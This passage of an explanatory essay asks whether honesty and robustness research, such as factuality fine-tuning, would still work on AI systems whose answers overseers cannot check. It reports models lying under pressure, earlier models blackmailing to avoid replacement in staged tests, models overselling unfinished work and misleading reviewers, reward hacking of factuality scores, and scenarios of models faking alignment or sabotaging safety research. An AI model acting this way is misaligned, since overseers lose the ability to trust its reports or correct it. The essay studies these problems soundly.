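# Expected transfer to superhuman AI as a test of the value of honesty and robustness research

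## What would it mean for an honesty or robustness technique to transfer to superhuman systems?

Honesty and robustness research is the part of AI safety that tries to stop AI models from stating falsehoods and from failing on inputs their developers did not foresee. Most of it relies at some point on a person who can tell a good output from a bad one. A technique transfers to superhuman systems if it still works when models produce answers that no such person can judge. The field has been considering such models since at least 2021, when the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in a call for alignment research, described the problem as building systems that are more capable than their designers and still dependably try to do what those designers intended.

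### How developers train and correct a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes for policymakers the stages in which developers build one. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but has no settled habit of answering questions, let alone answering them truthfully. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further to change its behaviour. They may use a smaller set of chosen examples, or reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the outputs and training pushes the model towards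 what they rate highly. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer and assign the reward instead.

The overseer is the person, team or other AI system that judges the model's answers, either during training or when the model is in use. A question is checkable if the overseer can establish the right answer with acceptable effort, and uncheckable otherwise. The distinction matters because the reward depends on the overseer's verdict, even when that verdict is wrong. If the overseer mistakes a fluent wrong answer for a right one, training makes the model more likely to give that answer.

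### Truthfulness, honesty and negligent falsehood

*Truthful and honest AI*, Owain Evans's part of Open Philanthropy's call, distinguishes truthfulness from honesty. A model is truthful to the degree that it avoids false statements, whatever it believes, and honest if it asserts only what it believes. In Evans's example, a model believes the Earth is flat. If it says so, it is honest but wrong. If it answers "round" because that answer does better on science quizzes, it is truthful but not honest.

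The insincere quiz-taker says true things about the Earth only because of the quiz. Its output looks exactly like that of an honest, well-informed model as long as the examiners know the answer, but nothing keeps it truthful when they are mistaken or don't know.

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, write these definitions as rules that must hold for every statement S, and add a term for having correct beliefs:

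- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is honest and free from delusion is also truthful, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. Honesty alone does not guarantee truthfulness, since an honest system's beliefs may be false. A system that has no beliefs and never says anything counts as honest, free from delusion, and truthful, so researchers also ask for models that are informative.

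For a model that is unsure, the definition of honesty needs probabilities. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, supply them. Let Y be the quantity a question asks about. The answer y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if, for every other possible value ŷ,

Pr(Y = y | what the model observes) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | what the model observes),

where the probabilities come from the model's own picture of the world. So a model that has to infer yesterday's sunshine from temperature and rainfall can give its honest best guess and be wrong. Friedl and colleagues also prove that the two properties meet at the top. In suitable environments, if a model is in a position to guess Y correctly, there is a threshold of capability above which its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones.

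All of this depends on what a model believes, which is not obvious for a language model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats honesty as undefined for practical purposes when researchers have no insight into what, if anything, a model takes to be true. One way around this is to define belief by behaviour. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) took a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. They then tested the model on the same matter in a situation that favoured a falsehood, such as drafting a press statement, and counted how often it contradicted that answer. Among ten prominent models, the rate of lying ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2.

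Newer models have long since replaced the ones tested, but the comparison by size is still useful. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). A test that scored only correct answers would have made the larger models look more honest. But Ren and colleagues chose propositions with known answers, so their results concern honesty on checkable questions.

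Evans and colleagues preferred to hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness rather than honesty, because outsiders cannot easily inspect a system's beliefs and a rule that demanded only honesty would leave a loophole for systems that sincerely believe convenient falsehoods. Since perfect truthfulness is out of reach, they settled on the avoidance of negligent falsehoods. No evaluator knows every truth, so a negligent falsehood is defined as a statement that is unacceptably *likely* to be false. It must also be one where the system could feasibly have known better, given its information and what AI of its day could understand, because it would be unfair to penalise a system for an error that all the evidence supported. A modern model that asserts without qualification that the Earth is flat commits a negligent falsehood, even if it is sincere. The same claim with a suitable caveat, such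 as that almost every scientist disagrees, would pass, because Evans and colleagues wanted systems to be able to challenge a mistaken consensus.

### Robustness

Robustness, in its core meaning, is keeping the intended behaviour on unusual inputs, including inputs chosen to cause failure. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term more loosely to cover noise, paraphrase, incomplete information, shifts in the data and deliberate manipulation. People also call a model robust when they mean only that it rarely goes wrong.

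A model that answers questions about medicines can be robust in three senses. In the weakest sense, it seldom errs on the ordinary questions its developers had in mind, which Bengio and colleagues call reliability. It is robust to changed conditions if it also copes with bad spelling, foreign brand names and drugs released after its training. It is robust against an adversary if a determined user, free to try any wording any number of times, still cannot get it to recommend a dangerous dose. Unlike a change in conditions, an attack is intentional. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) gives sensor noise, weather and drift over time as examples of changes without malice, whereas an attacker modifies the input to mislead the model.

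Success in one sense is weak evidence of success in the others. A model's average performance on ordinary questions is a poor guide to its performance on the worst question an attacker can devise. Researchers also can't infer robustness from a model's general ability alone. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) don't automatically become more reliable as they become more capable, so evaluators have to measure reliability separately.

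Honesty and robustness overlap in what Evans calls robust truthfulness. Ideally, a model would stay truthful on any input a person might plausibly type, including inputs meant to trick it. Evans also wanted to know whether models stay truthful when the topic shifts from things humans understand well to things they don't. In 2021, Evans thought nobody could test this directly on existing models, but that researchers could probably simulate it.

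### Two things that "transfer" can mean

Saying that a technique for making a model more truthful transfers may mean that it also works on a larger model. That is easy to test by applying the same training to the larger model, asking it questions with known answers, and counting the errors. It may instead mean that the technique works on questions the overseer cannot check, which can't be tested this way because there is no answer key.

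An example from Friedl and colleagues shows why success on a larger model does not establish that a technique will transfer to superhuman systems. An engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and developers train a model to predict the labels. Even if every label in the training set is right, training rewards a model that reports what the engineer would say just as much as one that reports whether the code is correct.

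If the exercise were repeated with a model ten times the size, and it made fewer mistakes on new code of the same difficulty, the technique would have transferred to a larger model. But this could happen whether the model reports on the code or predicts what the engineer would say. The two policies would give different answers on a hundred programs whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to find. A model that reports on the code would label all of them faulty, while a model that predicts the engineer would label them all correct and get a perfect score if the engineer did the grading. Results on the easier code could not have distinguished the two policies, however good the results or large the model.

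The example does not show which policy a real model would learn. Training might favour one for reasons unrelated to the labels, and experiments could partly answer whether it does.

Evans and colleagues met the same difficulty in considering how to enforce a truthfulness standard. Evaluators can penalise claims they cannot verify, which denies users the benefit of whatever the system understands better than the evaluators do, or they can assume such claims are correct, which lets the system lie freely. In 2021 the problem was not yet pressing, because a group of human experts could still outperform AI on almost any question. Evans and colleagues thought it very unclear whether a model trained to answer truthfully where people can evaluate its answers would continue to do so where they cannot, though this was the simplest hope.

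Robustness research has a similar problem, because testers can only count failures they recognise. When the medicines model recommends a lethal dose, any pharmacist can see that the attack has worked. But if a model were designing new compounds, and an odd input caused it to omit a hazard that no chemist yet knew about, the tester would record a pass.

### What counts as superhuman

Here, a model is "superhuman" relative to a particular overseer in a particular domain if it can produce outputs whose correctness that overseer cannot reliably judge. The model need not be better than people at everything, and outperforming the overseer is not enough. Chess programs beat every human player, but as Evans and colleagues note, people can still find out which of two moves is better by having programs play against each other.

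People may have the same data as an AI system and still be unable to judge its claims. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its laser-scanner readings to a human operator, who receives every point but cannot interpret them. Better instruments can let people judge questions they could not judge before. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and Johann Galle then observed the planet through a telescope in September 1846.

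As of late 2026, models are ahead of nearly all overseers in parts of mathematics. In September, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) listed new results from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in fields including high-dimensional geometry, group theory and lattice cryptography. Some results like these are hard to find but quick to check. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, on a Sunday in July, and that mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning.

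Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which was released on 20 November. The proof fills 17 million lines of code, and TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) called it unreadable to humans. But the code is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so the Lean and Mathlib communities could certify the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude was superhuman on this problem relative to a mathematician who has only the text to read, but not relative to one who also has a proof checker.

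People can still check much other work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises a model that fills in online forms, updates customer records and organises calendars, and a person can open a record and see whether it is right. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Such a score is possible only if someone can specify what a finished task looks like. Even easy checks take time, though, and a supervisor who could check any one of a million updated records will not check them all. Some questions were also uncheckable long before AI. For example, Evans and colleagues observe that people can reasonably disagree about what a minimum wage does to employment without either side making an obvious error.

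Some people think an honesty or robustness technique counts as safety progress only to the extent that we have reason to expect it to work on questions no overseer can check. Others think such work can be worth doing without that expectation. Jacob Hilton, for example, argues for working on truthful models as practice for harder alignment problems.

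## Why should transfer decide whether this research counts as safety progress?

A company that sells an AI model has good commercial reasons to stop it from making things up. Some safety researchers doubt that such improvements bring anyone closer to controlling systems far more capable than the people who oversee them. Their doubts combine into an argument:

1. The gravest risks come from AI systems whose work overseers cannot check.
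2. Present techniques for making models honest and robust rely on overseers who can check.
3. Companies would fix the failures of present models anyway, because customers pay for reliability.
4. So the safety value of present research lies in whatever still works once checking is no longer possible.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied this kind of reasoning to truthfulness in a 2022 essay. He expects a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI system's capabilities start to generalise to many new domains but its good behaviour does not. He compares this to humans, whom evolution selected for reproduction but who invented birth control. On this view, training a system to be truthful helps with the central problem only if truthfulness is more likely than other desirable properties to survive the turn, and Soares saw no reason to think it is. Nobody knew how to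 keep a highly capable system aimed even at a simple physical goal such as making diamond. Truth is a harder target, because defining it requires settling what counts as manipulation and what a system may honestly leave out.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who co-wrote *Truthful AI*, replied in the comments that the proposal was never meant to solve that part of the problem and that its benefits were meant to come in other ways.

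In March 2026, the writer plex made this argument about the whole field in *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*. Product alignment means having models that, as far as anyone can observe, do roughly what people ask. Superintelligence alignment means knowing how to build minds that would stay safe if they became strongly and generally superhuman. According to plex, product alignment attracts most of the effort because experiments give quick feedback, funders can judge the results, and the product immediately becomes more useful. Plex argues that this progress then falsely reassures people that superintelligence alignment is getting closer to being solved too.

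### Do the gravest risks come from systems nobody can check?

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thinks transfer should decide whether this research counts as safety progress, despite considering current models pretty well aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Hubinger explains that developers depend on being able to read a transcript, see what went wrong, correct it and try again. This stops working when a system does things too complex for the reader to follow, with faults too subtle to catch. Hubinger wrote that this had not really happened yet. Models have since produced at least one mathematical proof too long for anyone to read through, but a computer could check it.

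Hubinger worries most about a threat that developers have barely encountered. Training a model on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, rewards it for gathering resources and influence. A model with goals of its own might then behave well during training to keep those goals. In early 2024 Hubinger estimated a 20–25% chance of a catastrophe from this threat and a 5–10% chance from pre-training alone, and has since lowered the second estimate to 1–5%.

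Serious harm can also come from failures that an expert would recognise immediately. If a user tricks a model into explaining how to make a nerve agent, any chemist can see that the safeguard has failed. This danger also grows with capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tested language models on knowledge relevant to biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and found that this knowledge rose steeply with general ability. The premise is therefore plausible for harm from an AI system that pursues its own ends, but much less plausible for harm from people who misuse one.

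Adrià Garriga-Alonso, commenting on Hubinger's essay, doubted that overseers would ever face a system far more capable than they are. Garriga-Alonso argued that each model is only slightly more capable than the last, so an aligned model N can help people align model N+1, which can help with N+2, and developers can learn from mistakes along the way. Hubinger agreed that this was the main hope but saw two ways it could fail. A misaligned model too weak to seize power could still sabotage safety research to align its successor to itself instead of to people. And if capabilities grow exponentially, the gap between one model and the next keeps widening.

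Another commenter, who had worked on the Epoch Capabilities Index (a scale that combines many benchmarks), objected that scores on the index had been rising linearly. Hubinger pointed instead to AI revenue and the length of tasks that models can complete, both of which had grown exponentially. This part of the dispute is largely about units, since the logarithm of an exponential is a straight line. Both sides need to know how hard it is for model N to oversee model N+1, and none of these scales measures that.

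A commenter on plex's essay suggested two terms that fit this dispute, and plex added a note saying they put the point more crisply. Alignment is *local* if the evidence is good enough to show that it holds within a known regime. It is *asymptotic* if there is some reason to be confident that uncertainty about alignment falls as the model does more work, including building its successors.

Suppose, for illustration, that each generation of models has an independent 1% chance of permanently losing its safe behaviour. The chance that the behaviour survives 50 generations is then 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If the risk instead starts at 1% and halves with every generation, the chance of survival stays at about 98% however many generations follow. Garriga-Alonso's chain of models needs something like the second pattern, and success with the next model up does not show that the risk falls this way.

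How much has to transfer also depends on what other protections people have. According to plex, a model is not aligned in the original sense of the word if someone can use it to write attacks on other models' safeguards and so enable dangerous research. One commenter called this a straw man, because a researcher who wants to defend against an attack may need a copy of it to study. Another thought that governments could prevent dangerous AI development through surveillance, as they do with nuclear weapons, so that safety would not depend entirely on the model's own refusals. In plex's view, a world with strong superintelligence would still need systems that nobody can use to destroy everything.

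### Do present techniques depend on checking?

At the start of 2026, people at the leading AI companies could still read and understand what their models produced. Jan Leike of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that the field was therefore still working "on easy mode". People relied on this understanding to make training data, review transcripts and tell whether a change had helped. Anthropic's best overall measure of alignment was already largely automatic, with one AI agent trying to provoke bad behaviour and a second model judging the result. But Leike expected that once people no longer understood a model's actions, working this way would be like raising a score on a test they could neither look at nor fully trust.

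Garriga-Alonso thought the dependence on human supervision was already weakening. Developers can train a model on a written list of principles with little human labelling, and simple detectors that read a model's internal activity have caught deception in models that researchers built to deceive. Hubinger replied that, in his experience, Anthropic still relied extensively on direct human review to catch alignment problems.

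*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) also describes a difficulty of principle. Nobody can safely put a very advanced system where it could do serious harm and watch what it does, so researchers have to work on stand-ins, such as honesty, for what they care about. Hubinger's main hope for avoiding this dependence on stand-ins is interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. A more capable model can act more convincingly in a test, but it is not clear that it gets any better at not thinking about the fact that it is acting. Hubinger still saw some chance that interpretability will get harder as models develop more alien concepts.

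A technique developed with checking may still work without it. A pupil who learned long division from marked homework can usually still divide after the marking stops. One of plex's commenters raised this objection and asked for evidence that current methods would fail to carry over to more capable models. If developers train a model on a set of principles, each successor might hold them more deeply than the last. A second commenter asked for evidence that the methods would carry over, and argued that companies should have to prove safety before they proceed.

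Who bears the burden of proof doesn't determine what will happen. The best reason plex gives for pessimism is an asymmetry in feedback. An AI that lacks a capability gets corrective feedback from the world, because a task either gets done or it doesn't. Feedback about alignment comes from a particular judge, and a strong enough learner may find where that judge is wrong. This is a reason to expect trouble where checking fails, but we can't use it to estimate how much.

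### Would companies fix present failures anyway?

This premise devalues existing work more than the other two do, and it has the least support. The evidence for it is that visible failures have been decreasing. Leike reports that the Claude models of late 2025 were much better aligned than those of May 2025, and that OpenAI's and Google's models improved over the same period. In staged tests, earlier models had been willing to blackmail people to avoid being replaced. After some fairly simple additional training, the rate of such behaviour in Anthropic's models fell to essentially zero. However, Anthropic's alignment researchers did this work. Their success shows that the failures were fixable, but not that the company would have fixed them without people whose job was safety.

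Boaz Barak observes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable. He does not think alignment has improved enough to match the higher stakes.

Customers can only ask for fixes to faults they notice. Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) describes faults that are easy to miss. Working mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Greenblatt found that the models oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they clearly had not. On very hard tasks, they often cheated without making this clear. Misleading write-ups sometimes got past a second copy of the model acting as reviewer. These problems were worst on tasks that were hard to check with a program, and Greenblatt's impression was that the models' apparent usefulness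 was improving faster than their actual usefulness.

Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that these particular behaviours would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and a 45% chance that they would almost entirely disappear. But Greenblatt thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking an answer is not much easier than producing it. This is one researcher's experience with two models that newer ones have replaced, on tasks much harder than most customers set. Still, it is not clear that developers have solved the problem. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, released CheatBench, a benchmark that measures how often AI agents take dishonest shortcuts when honest work is difficult.

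If Greenblatt is right, commercial pressure works well on errors that users see and gets weaker as checking gets harder. That supports moving safety effort away from obvious mistakes. But commercial pressure would still miss a large class of faults that a specialist could find with a day's work and a paying customer never will. Neither the market nor a test of transfer to superhuman systems gives anyone much reason to work on these faults, yet they can do harm now. Greenblatt expects them to hinder safety research in particular, because so much of it is hard to check.

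### No transfer, no credit?

In the strict version of this conclusion, a result counts as safety progress only if it transfers. In the looser, expected-value version, the chance of transfer is one factor among several.

The critics quoted above are closer to the looser version. Soares endorses work on various other real problems and praises the people doing it. In a footnote, plex grants that product alignment can help, and may even be on the path to success, as long as the plan includes solving the other problem at some stage.

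The expected-value version can be written as

V = p·t·S + N − C

where V is the value of a research programme, p the chance that the research succeeds, t the chance that a successful result transfers, and S the benefit if it does. N is the benefit by other routes, such as research experience, and C is the harm done if the work speeds up the deployment of dangerous systems.

One research programme fine-tunes models to state fewer falsehoods, while another looks for a training method that would work even in the worst case anyone can describe.

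| Programme | p | t | S | N | C | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality tuning | 0.9 | 0.05 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Worst-case research | 0.05 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

The worst-case programme is sixteen times better than factuality tuning on t alone, but it is eighteen times less likely to succeed, so its value is slightly lower. Small changes would reverse the order. If the worst-case programme's chance of success were 0.06 instead of 0.05, its value would be 0.48 and it would lead. It would also lead if the harm from factuality tuning were 1.1 instead of 1, which would cut factuality tuning's value to 0.35.

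A benefit of 10 may be far too low if human survival is at stake. Raising S to 1,000 gives 45 for factuality tuning and 40 for the worst-case programme. N and C now hardly matter, so it is fair to ignore side benefits when the stakes are this large. But p still matters, because it multiplies the stakes just as t does.

Cotton-Barratt replied to Soares partly by saying that the hard part of alignment felt "slippery", and that someone who attacked it too early was liable to do work that would later seem to have missed the point. Cotton-Barratt preferred to work on related problems and return to the hard part from time to time. Soares answers this kind of worry by considering the whole field, where a hundred fairly independent attempts at the hard problem would be encouraging even if each looked unlikely to succeed. If each attempt has a 5% chance and all are fully independent, the chance that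 at least one succeeds is 23% with five attempts and over 99% with a hundred. Real programmes share assumptions and tend to fail together, so the true figure would be lower. Still, a low chance of success per attempt is a weaker objection to a field that makes many attempts than to a single researcher's choice of project. Plex estimated that only some tens of people in the world were working on the main difficulties.

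The formula leaves out the claim that companies would fix present failures anyway. To include it, p must be the *increase* in the chance of success that the research brings. Suppose companies would have an 80% chance of solving the factuality problem on their own, and the extra research raises this to 90%. The first term then falls from 0.45 to 0.1 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.05. N and C also shrink, but in this example they cancel. The worst-case programme, which no customer is asking for, is now worth eight times as much as the factuality research. In this comparison, whether others would do the work anyway matters more than any plausible adjustment to t.

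Leike would change the target of transfer, because he thinks people do not have to align a superintelligence directly. They have to build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. That model can then work on aligning more capable models. People could still check its work, because it would fall within their own expertise. A technique is much more likely to transfer to such a model than to one far beyond human understanding, so t rises for nearly every technique.

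A commenter on Leike's essay replied that research involves too many small judgements to check, such as which result looks odd enough to pursue. Human scientists manage because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, but many copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* also lists measuring alignment among the tasks for which human judgement is systematically flawed. If these critics are right, an automated researcher would raise questions whose answers people can't check well before it became superhuman in general.

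### A rival test: does the work merely make models more capable?

The Center for AI Safety uses a different test, which excludes work that makes systems safer only by raising their general capabilities. Its aim is to improve safety relative to everything else. The test does not depend on whether overseers can check the results.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues, most of them at the Center, developed a way to measure this. They collected several dozen language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, put the tests on a common scale, and found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. For chat models, this combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and a model's position along it served as its capabilities score. They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between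 the two rankings. A correlation near 1 suggests that the safety benchmark mostly measures capability. They treated correlations below 0.4 as low.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions on long texts, used in oversight research | 0.89 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common human misconceptions | 0.81 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in oversight research | 0.78 |
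| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

The figures describe models from 2024 and earlier. At the time, a developer could advertise progress on truthfulness simply by training a bigger model, which is the practice the title refers to. The negative figures point to problems that got worse as models became more capable. The idea that customers will pay for a fix applies especially poorly to sycophancy, since some customers enjoy agreement.

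The choice of metric can decide whether research appears to be safety progress. Ren and colleagues used two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure, had a correlation of about 0.96 with accuracy, because part of it improves whenever a model gets more answers right. With that part removed, the correlation was 0.20. Honesty and accuracy also moved in opposite directions on the MASK benchmark, so work on honesty can show progress that isn't just higher accuracy, while much work on truthfulness does not.

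More recent evidence suggests treating any single correlation with caution. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for AI agents. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model to say whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Its main score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The share of harmless records that a model correctly judged harmless had a correlation with MMLU of only 0.16, although an earlier test of just nine models had given 0.85. Another weakness of the main score is that a program that always answered "unsafe" would get 0.69, beating five of the 21 models that gave valid answers, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

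A project can pass the capability test but fail the transfer test. One example is training a chatbot to refuse known jailbreaks that ask for recognisably dangerous instructions. In the 2024 data, resistance to such attacks did not increase with general ability, so the work counts as distinct from capability research. But the training works only because someone can recognise a dangerous answer, so its developers have no reason to expect it to cover hazards nobody has recognised.

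Scalable oversight research tries to extend people's ability to judge systems more capable than themselves. A method that succeeded would meet the transfer test. Yet researchers have commonly tested such methods by whether they produce more correct answers on benchmarks like GPQA and QuALITY, and Ren and colleagues concluded that many of them were relabeled general capability work.

In the formula, a capability test mainly checks for a large C and for results that would have arrived without the research, while a transfer test checks for a small t. Harmless, neglected work may still fail to transfer. Ren and colleagues would distrust the transfer argument because they found that plausible verbal arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks track capability. Their concern is reasonable for arguments with many steps. But correlating benchmark scores, as they did, can't replace the argument,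 because every benchmark they used needs an answer key or a judge, and the disagreement is about questions that have neither.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) says that work that increases the general competence of AI systems can count as existential safety research if researchers carry it out as part of a coherent plan to generalise it and apply it to existential risk. Such work does not count automatically, so two teams could run the same factuality experiment and only the one with such a plan would qualify.

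## How does fine-tuning for factuality work, and where does it depend on someone who can check?

Fine-tuning for factuality trains a model to state fewer falsehoods in ordinary prose, such as a biography or an answer about an illness. Having people check everything the model writes would be slow and expensive. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, cite an earlier project in which professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes per biography and checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000.

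OpenAI's WebGPT (2021), an early attempt to make checking easier, was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and cited the pages it used. A person judging an answer could compare it with the cited passages instead of researching the topic from scratch. Search reduces false statements, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, but it doesn't settle what a model should write when it finds nothing useful.

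### One biography, step by step

Tian and colleagues used no human checkers in training. They worked with Llama-1 and Llama-2, small open models from Meta, and illustrated their method with a request for a biography of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma.

1. **Sampling.** Llama-1 writes ten short biographies, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. In the one that Tian and colleagues print, Ma is a flautist, born in Paris in 1951, who made albums with the violinist Lang Lang. Paris is right, but Ma was born in 1955, and Lang Lang is a pianist.
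2. **Splitting.** GPT-3.5, a more capable model from OpenAI, breaks each biography into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951".
3. **Scoring.** A program estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and averages the results to give the biography a score.
4. **Pairing.** The program compares every biography with every other and marks the one with the higher score as preferred. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set yield up to 13,320 pairs, minus ties.
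5. **Training.** The model learns from the pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO).

For a request x with preferred answer A and rejected answer B, DPO adjusts the model to reduce

−log σ( β log [π(A|x) / π₀(A|x)] − β log [π(B|x) / π₀(B|x)] ).

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability that it assigned before this training, σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The quantity falls when A gains probability relative to B. The formula doesn't refer to truth, so if someone swapped the labels on every pair, the same procedure would teach the model to make more mistakes.

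So the scoring step has to distinguish true claims from false ones, and Tian and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. In one, a small model trained for fact-checking compares each claim in a biography with the Wikipedia article on Ma, and the biography's score is the share of claims that the article supports. If the article supports two of the six claims in the flautist biography and five of six in another, the scores are 0.33 and 0.83, and the second biography is preferred.

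The other method replaces Wikipedia with the model's own confidence. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "In what year was Yo-Yo Ma born?", and Llama-1 answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of those answers that fall in the largest group of matching answers. This relies on an earlier finding that large language models are fairly well calibrated, meaning that the answers they give more consistently are more often right.

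The confidence score measures how consistently the model answers a question, regardless of which answer the biography gave. Suppose Llama-1 answers "1955" 15 times, "1951" three times and something else twice. The claim scores 0.75 whether the biography gave 1955 or 1951. In effect, the method prefers biographies that keep to subjects on which the model answers consistently. If the model had answered "1951", the false date, all 20 times, a biography that gave 1951 would have earned a perfect score for that claim.

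### What the two scores achieved in 2023

The Llama-2 results below are averages per answer. For every training method, Tian and colleagues counted true and false claims by checking them against Wikipedia.

| Training | Biographies: true / false claims | Share true | Medical answers: true / false claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chat version (RLHF) | 19.0 / 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 63.6% |
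| Wikipedia score | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |
| Confidence score | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4% |

Compared with the chat version, training on the Wikipedia score cut the share of false claims by 58% for biographies and 40% for medical answers. Training on the confidence score cut it by about 39% and 19%, and the resulting biographies contained far fewer true claims. With Llama-1, training on the confidence score barely helped on medical questions. The share of true claims rose from 63.0% to 64.2%, but the number of false claims per answer rose from 6.3 to 6.9.

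Human raters confirmed the gains from training on the Wikipedia score, rating Llama-1's biographies 58% accurate before the training and 85% accurate after it. But each rater had the relevant Wikipedia article to consult, and Tian and colleagues had chosen only people and illnesses that have one. They needed a reference text to find out that the confidence method worked, even though that method can run without one.

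### Models exploit the score

Models that reason at length before answering made the problem more pressing. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found that two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, hallucinated (produced plausible falsehoods) at rates 10 and 13 percentage points higher than comparable models not trained to reason this way. They suspected this was because developers had concentrated on rewards for mathematics and code and neglected factual accuracy.

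The model was trained with reinforcement learning instead of on a fixed set of pairs. It kept writing new answers and received a score for each. An automatic checker extracted the claims from each answer and searched the web for evidence. When the score was the share of claims that were right, the model wrote shorter and vaguer answers, since it is much easier to get one fact right than fifty. When the score also rewarded detail, the model tended to pad its answers. In an early experiment, a model asked to explain who Leon Wildes was said that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

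The reward they settled on is

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW,

where T is the number of claims, F the number that the evidence supports, and W is 1 if a judging model prefers the answer to the one the original model would have given, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ are set by hand. An answer with ten claims, all correct, gets 0.91 from the first term, while one with 45 correct claims out of 50 gets 0.88. A λ of just 0.02 is enough to put the longer answer ahead. On six tests, the trained model's hallucination rate was lower by 23.1 percentage points on average, and its answers contained 23% more correct facts.

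Chen and colleagues could fix the reward because they could read the answer about Wildes and see that it was useless. An automatic checker had replaced people in judging individual claims, but people still had to notice when a high-scoring answer wasn't a good one.

Other successors to Tian's method change what the model learns from each answer or when the checking happens. A preferred biography can still contain false sentences, and ordinary DPO makes those more likely too. In *Mask-DPO* (2025), a trained annotator labels each sentence correct or incorrect, and the model learns only from the correct content of the preferred answer and the incorrect content of the rejected one. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces web searches during training with a factual checklist and a model that scores truthfulness. The checklist draws on what the original model could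 already state correctly, so something must first verify that knowledge.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that each stage of a model's development contributes to false statements. Some facts in the pre-training text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could use to work them out. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The proof uses the fact that a model's error rate when it writes is, roughly, at least twice its error rate on the easier task of telling valid statements from invalid ones.

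Later training could teach the model to admit when it does not know, but developers mostly judge models by tests that discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine marked answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Under such marking, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

They propose telling the model in the instructions how confident it needs to be. If the threshold is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then expects

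p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

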